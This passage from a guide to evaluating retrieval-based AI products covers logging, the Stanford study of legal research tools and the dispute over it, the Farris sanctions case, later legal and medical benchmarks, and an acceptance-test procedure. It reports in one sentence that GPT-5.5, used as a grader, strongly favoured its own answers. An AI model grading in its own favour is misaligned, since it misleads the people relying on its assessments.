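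In use, there are no reference answers, so the logs have to contain enough to reconstruct what happened. For each question, a firm should record:

- the user's original words, the rewritten query and the text that the system converted into a vector
- every passage that the search returned, with its rank, score and document version
- the passages that remained after reranking, and the exact context that the generator received
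- the answer and its citations, and any error messages
- the versions of the generator, embedding model, prompt and index
- the access rights that applied to the search
- the user's feedback and any follow-up question

These logs contain confidential passages, so they need access controls at least as strict as those on the documents.

RAGLog, a tool built by Naveed and colleagues, searches the logs for faults at each stage, for about half a cent per question. It found 78% of the faulty stages in their test, but about a third of the stages it flagged had no fault. Two coding agents given the same logs, Claude Code and Codex, found fewer than half of the faulty stages but raised fewer false alarms. LLM judges decided which stages counted as faulty in all of these results, so the results may overstate how well the tool finds what an engineer would call a fault.

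User feedback is easier to collect but less informative. Bloomberg followed more than 200 users for five months after launch, and the rate of favourable ratings was 28% higher, in relative terms, than with the earlier system. Kabra and colleagues caution that the interface and the mix of users also affect such ratings. An employee given a fluent but wrong answer about leave may well click thumbs-up. Someone who knows the policies should therefore read a random sample of answers every week, including ones that nobody complained about, and add each new kind of failure to the test set.

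## Judging a product bought from a vendor

The tests in the previous section involve changing one part of the system at a time to find a fault. Someone who buys a finished product can't do that, because the vendor chooses the retriever, the generator and the prompt, and may change any of them without notice. The buyer can judge only the answers, the citations and whatever the vendor discloses.

One product may also run on several models. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes Doctorina, a clinical product whose source code assigned four OpenAI models to different jobs. A doctor using the product would have no way to tell that GPT-5 produced the final recommendation while o3-mini, an older and smaller model, handled the references.

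Some tests from outside are still possible:

| What the buyer wants to know | Test from outside | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Did the search find the right document? | Compare the documents listed with the answer to those an expert would use | Which passages the generator received |
| Can the generator use the right passage? | Paste or upload the passage with the question, if the product allows it | Whether the product also searched |
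| Are the answers stable? | Ask again, in other words, in another mode and a month later | Which part changed |
| Is the specialist product worth its price? | Put the same questions to a general-purpose model with web search | Which part of the product makes the difference |

### The Stanford test of legal research tools

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) reports the first preregistered test of commercial legal research tools, meaning that the researchers registered their questions before running them. They ran the test between March and May 2024, so its results don't describe the products on sale now.

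Of the 202 questions, 80 were on general legal research, 70 were about a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law, 22 had a false premise and 30 asked for a simple fact, such as who wrote an opinion. Lawyers on the team graded every answer by hand. A fourth person checked 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grades on 85% of them (a kappa of 0.77).

An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim. An answer could therefore match the retrieved passages and still count as hallucinated, for example if it faithfully described a case that had been overruled. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

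| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | Over 1 in 6 | 175 words |

LexisNexis makes the first product, and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, makes the other two. All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without any search.

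Magesh and colleagues point out that Westlaw's longer answers gave it more chances to make a mistake. Among complete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's and 44% of Westlaw's contained a hallucination. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's and kept its own error rate per word, about 31% would have contained a hallucination. Length therefore probably explains less than half of the gap.

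The researchers chose hard questions to test the vendors' claims that retrieval had solved the problem, so the rates don't estimate how often a lawyer would have encountered a hallucination in everyday work.

### Why the searches failed

The products listed the documents they retrieved, but not the passages the generator received. The researchers could suggest likely causes of the hallucinations by comparing the documents with the answers. The table gives the share of each product's hallucinated answers that each cause contributed to, and one answer could have several causes.

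| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source didn't apply (wrong court, place or statute, or overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The generator misread or misreasoned | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The generator accepted the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI's errors came mostly from search, while Westlaw often retrieved useful documents and then misinterpreted them. Lexis+ AI had only about 34 hallucinated answers, so the percentages for its causes of error are rough.

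Some searches failed because they matched words instead of legal ideas. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal trials, Lexis+ AI relied on a source defining "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. Another query involved an airline that wanted a court to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. Practical Law retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the answer depended on the law of negligence. To search well, it would have had to identify the legal issue first.

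Other searches found text that was on the right subject but legally out of date. In a trial query, Lexis+ AI cited a real case that was still good law, but repeated its description of *Casey*, an abortion ruling that the Supreme Court had since overturned. Checking only the cited case would not have caught this error.

Westlaw sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing any case. The researchers suspect that it added citations after writing the answer and left out any case that its database marked as no longer good law. If so, the false statement stayed in the answer, but the reader lost the citation that would have shown the case was overruled. The researchers couldn't confirm this from outside the system, but the possibility is a good reason for a buyer to check any sentence without a citation.

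### The dispute over the results

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only a collection of guides, templates and articles. It left out Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. LawSites (2024) reported that critics called the comparison unfair. One example question in the study was why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the same-sex marriage case. Ginsburg didn't dissent, and Ask Practical Law AI failed to say so. A law firm's head of knowledge services put the same question to the Westlaw product, which corrected the false premise.

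Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw product. The company then granted access, and the team repeated the test. The Westlaw product gave far more accurate answers than Practical Law but hallucinated almost twice as often as either of the other two products.

LexisNexis objected that the researchers had never contacted the company, had used a broad definition of hallucination and had tested a version that the company replaced in late April. It also used the first results in a marketing piece, *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024). The company had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, meaning that each link led to a real document. Lexis+ AI linked to a real case, *Luther v. Locke*, when asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. The answer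 met the company's definition because the linked case was real, but a lawyer could not use it.

In June 2024, Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy. The tests used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Mike Dahn, Westlaw's head of product management, suggested that the Stanford test included types of questions customers rarely ask. He may well be right, but his reply doesn't include any questions or answers, or define accuracy. The Stanford team released half of its questions, answers and grades, and withheld the rest to keep them out of future training data.

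Dahn later argued in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024) that the debate had ignored how much harm errors do and how useful an answer with an error can be. The cost formula in the section on generators partly supports this argument. If research takes an hour by hand and checking an answer takes 20 minutes, a product with negligible running costs saves time as long as it is right more than a third of the time, so even 42% accuracy could be worth paying for. This calculation assumes that the lawyer checks every answer and catches every error.

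### Whether the study is out of date

In May 2026, LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* called the Stanford study "old and outdated" and criticised people who still cite it against vendors. It argued that both specialist tools and general models had become much more accurate, but gave no measurements. It is right about the headline figures, since 17% and 33% are too old to quote as the error rate of a product sold in December 2026.

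But progress may be less even than LLRX suggests. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which invented citations didn't steadily decline. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best GPT-4o version of mid-2024.

LLRX also used archived web pages to trace how vendors changed their claims. LexisNexis changed "hallucination-free" to "trustworthy" in the title of a post about its citations. One lawyer who had quoted the original promise to a court was fined $3,500. Harvey, another legal AI company, seems never to have made such a promise, and it published its own hallucination rate. Several vendors now tell customers to "trust but verify", which moves the work of finding errors to the buyer.

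### *United States v. Farris*

An opinion from the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, shows what can happen when the buyer skips that work. In *United States v. Farris* (3 April 2026), a court-appointed lawyer who was challenging a client's sentence used CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI platform. A member of the lawyer's staff uploaded documents from the trial court, CoCounsel wrote a first draft, and the lawyer then worked on it for six hours.

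The judges grew suspicious when they noticed that the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They found three quotations credited to real sources that didn't appear in those sources or in any other authority they could find. The brief also misstated the outcomes of two real cases. It claimed that the court had reversed a tougher sentence in *Washington*, when the court had upheld it. In *Anthony*, the court had set aside the increase, but over a counting method unrelated to this appeal.

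The court held that lawyers must verify every citation and proposition they submit, even when they use tools from trusted legal technology companies, and cited the Stanford study on this point. The lawyer was not excused because the cited cases were real, and fell short of a lawyer's duties by leaving the supervision to staff. The court removed the lawyer from the case, refused payment for the appeal and referred the matter for possible discipline. The client had to wait for a new lawyer and new briefs. The judges don't discuss in their opinion whether Thomson Reuters bears any responsibility.

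This brief would have passed a check that each citation leads to a real document. A program that searched the cited sources for the quoted words would have caught the three quotations, but someone had to read the two cases to find that the brief misstated them.

We can't tell from one case how often CoCounsel makes such errors. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. We can't get CoCounsel's error rate from the tracker either, because it counts only the cases that someone noticed and isn't limited to retrieval products.

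### Later tests in law

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and with lawyers who used no generative AI. Law firms supplied 200 research questions with reference answers. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each response without knowing where it came from. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and presentation for 10%.

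The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the legal products averaged 80%, the same as ChatGPT with web search, but they scored six points higher than ChatGPT on their sources. Scores were 14 points lower on average on the 14 questions that involved several jurisdictions.

The largest vendors are missing from these results. Vals AI tests a product only with the vendor's consent and lets the vendor withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. The published scores may therefore overstate how well the market as a whole performs. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer. Alexi announced (2025) that an "independent benchmark" had validated its performance.

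In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) at Stanford tested the two market leaders again, this time with 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law across the US states. They used the products' tools for comparing states. Westlaw answered 58% of the questions correctly, Lexis+ AI 64%, and STARA, a research tool developed at Stanford, 83%.

Westlaw, one of the two commercial products, found 91% of the provisions in the answer key, but only half of its "yes" answers were right. The other, Lexis+ AI, found only 29% of the provisions, but 69% of its "yes" answers were right. Someone who wants a list of laws to check by hand might prefer Westlaw, since a false entry is easier to spot than a missing one.

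How the researchers used a product also affected its answers. Westlaw accepted only 300 characters per query, so they had to cut most of the background to each question. For 24 questions, they asked Lexis+ AI about all the states at once and then about three at a time. Half of the answers changed, and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. Westlaw answered "yes" to all 24 questions both times, so its answers didn't change, but seven of them were wrong.

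Afane and colleagues have a stake in STARA's success. They found that the answer key, which government lawyers had compiled, was often incomplete. In 181 answers, STARA reported a law that the key didn't list, and 135 of those answers were right. Correcting the key raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%, but nobody made the same full correction for the commercial products, so the fair comparison uses the original 83%.

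The 2024 and 2026 tests used different questions and different features of the products, so they can't show whether Westlaw or Lexis+ AI has improved. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that the whole field has this problem, because tests appear slowly while products change quickly, and each test measures a different task.

### Two medical tests with opposite results

OpenEvidence is a product that answers doctors' questions from medical literature. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, all with web search, on 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence in June 2026. For each question, a doctor in the relevant specialty compared two answers without knowing which products they came from.

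OpenEvidence came first on all five measures: accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of verification and completeness. Doctors rated it more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons and less accurate in 15%, with the rest tied. Its lead was smaller but still clear on questions from a public benchmark.

OpenEvidence ran the survey and collected the data. The researchers who analysed the results are not affiliated with the company and did not know which product was which. The company emailed 12,000 doctors, of whom 149 completed the evaluation. Half of them already had OpenEvidence accounts, but those without accounts also preferred OpenEvidence, by a smaller margin.

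A product could win most comparisons and still make dangerous mistakes, because a preference doesn't show how often an answer is wrong. The median time per comparison was about two minutes, hardly enough to check two answers against their sources. In the main analysis, the doctors didn't see the citations.

Feng and colleagues describe an earlier study with the opposite result, in which general-purpose tools beat specialist ones, including OpenEvidence. Its 12 graders came from one institution and scored each answer separately, and its questions came from an organisation's ChatGPT accounts. In both studies, the questions came from users of the kind of product that won. That may be a coincidence, but people probably learn to ask each tool the questions it answers well. A hospital should therefore test products with questions from its own staff.

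Feng and colleagues also had the three general models judge the same pairs of answers. The models mostly agreed with the doctors on the winner but ranked the others differently, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. A buyer comparing products shouldn't use a model from one of the competing vendors to grade the answers.

### How the sectors differ

A buyer in finance or customer service can't rely on any of these scores. Such a buyer might consider the OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai products, but the test of those products used only public trivia. The sectors also differ in ways that change what a test should look for, and the table outlines these differences.

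| Sector | Cost of a wrong answer | Who can notice it | How fast the documents change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | A lost argument, a penalty for the lawyer or delay for the client | The lawyer who reads the source; otherwise the opponent or the judge | New rulings every day, while old rules stay in print |
| Medicine | Harm to a patient | A specialist, if the answer looks odd; rarely the patient | New studies constantly, guidelines and drug warnings irregularly |
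| Finance | Losses for a customer or a breach of the rules | A compliance officer, often in a later review | Rules now and then, rates and prices daily |
| Customer service | Usually small, but repeated for many customers | Hardly anyone, since the customer doesn't know the policy | Whenever the firm changes a price or policy |

In law, a trained reader can find most errors by opening the source, but that takes time. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a US public defender describes answers from Westlaw and Lexis that sounded reasonable but cited cases that didn't support them. Tools can also cite outdated rules. In the test of state laws, STARA cited a Michigan formula that remains in the state's code but applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000.

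In medicine, a wrong answer may cause harm before anyone can check it, so a buyer should test whether the product reflects recent changes in guidance. In finance, figures that change daily should come from a live database instead of a document index.

No expert reads a customer service answer before the customer acts on it, and the firm may have to honour it. This makes customer service a harder case than it seems, although each mistake usually costs little. Magesh and colleagues mention an airline in Canada that was liable for negligent misrepresentation because of its chatbot's output. The firm needs to test daily whether the product states current prices and policies correctly.

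### What to ask the vendor

A vendor that won't reveal its prompt or models can still answer these questions:

- **Which documents does the product search?** Ask whether it has the full text, and how soon it adds new documents and removes withdrawn ones. A review titled *OpenEvidence* lists the product's licensing deals with several medical publishers as of April 2026, but couldn't establish whether its model had trained on the full text from all of them.
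- **What does the accuracy figure mean?** Ask for the questions, the definition of an error, the treatment of refusals, the graders, the date and the product version.
- **When does the product change?** Ask for notice before a new model or index goes live, and for a version number with each answer. OpenEvidence had no version number for Feng and colleagues to report.
- **What can a user see?** Ask for the exact passages behind each answer and for logs that the buyer can export.
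- **What are the limits?** Ask about the maximum length of a query and how the modes differ.
- **May the buyer test it?** Get permission in writing, including permission to send questions by program and to share the results. LexisNexis' terms barred programmatic access at the time of the Stanford study.
- **Who pays for a mistake?** Have a lawyer compare the contract with the sales material.

### A short acceptance test

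A buyer can run this test during a trial period, before signing a long contract.

1. Collect 100 recent questions from the people who will use the product. Have an expert write the answers and a second expert check them, since even the government's key had gaps. Add 20 questions of the rare but risky kinds listed in the previous section, and score these separately. Don't show the vendor any of them.
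2. Set the pass mark before seeing any answers. Suppose the vendor claims 90% accuracy. If that were true of the buyer's questions, 16 or more wrong answers in 100 would occur only about 4% of the time, so a result that bad is good evidence against the claim. A hundred questions can't separate a product that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 93% of the time.
3. Put the same questions to a general-purpose model with web search and, if possible, to someone using the current method.
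4. Hide the product names and have two experts grade the answers. For each important claim, they should check that the source exists, supports the claim, applies in the right place and was in force on the right date. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes a similar list for law, which also covers the type of court and the stage of the case. Search each source for any words quoted from it, and check the claims that have no citation.
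5. Count wrong answers, needless refusals and omissions separately, and weigh them with the penalties described in the section on declining to answer.
6. Ask 20 of the questions again on another day, in different words and in every mode that staff might use. Investigate any answer whose substance changes.
7. Time how long it takes to check each answer. If checking takes nearly as long as doing the research by hand, the product saves little, however accurate it is.
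8. After buying, rerun a fixed set of questions every month and after each update that the vendor announces. Keep some questions back from all earlier rounds, in case the vendor has tuned the product on the ones it has already received.
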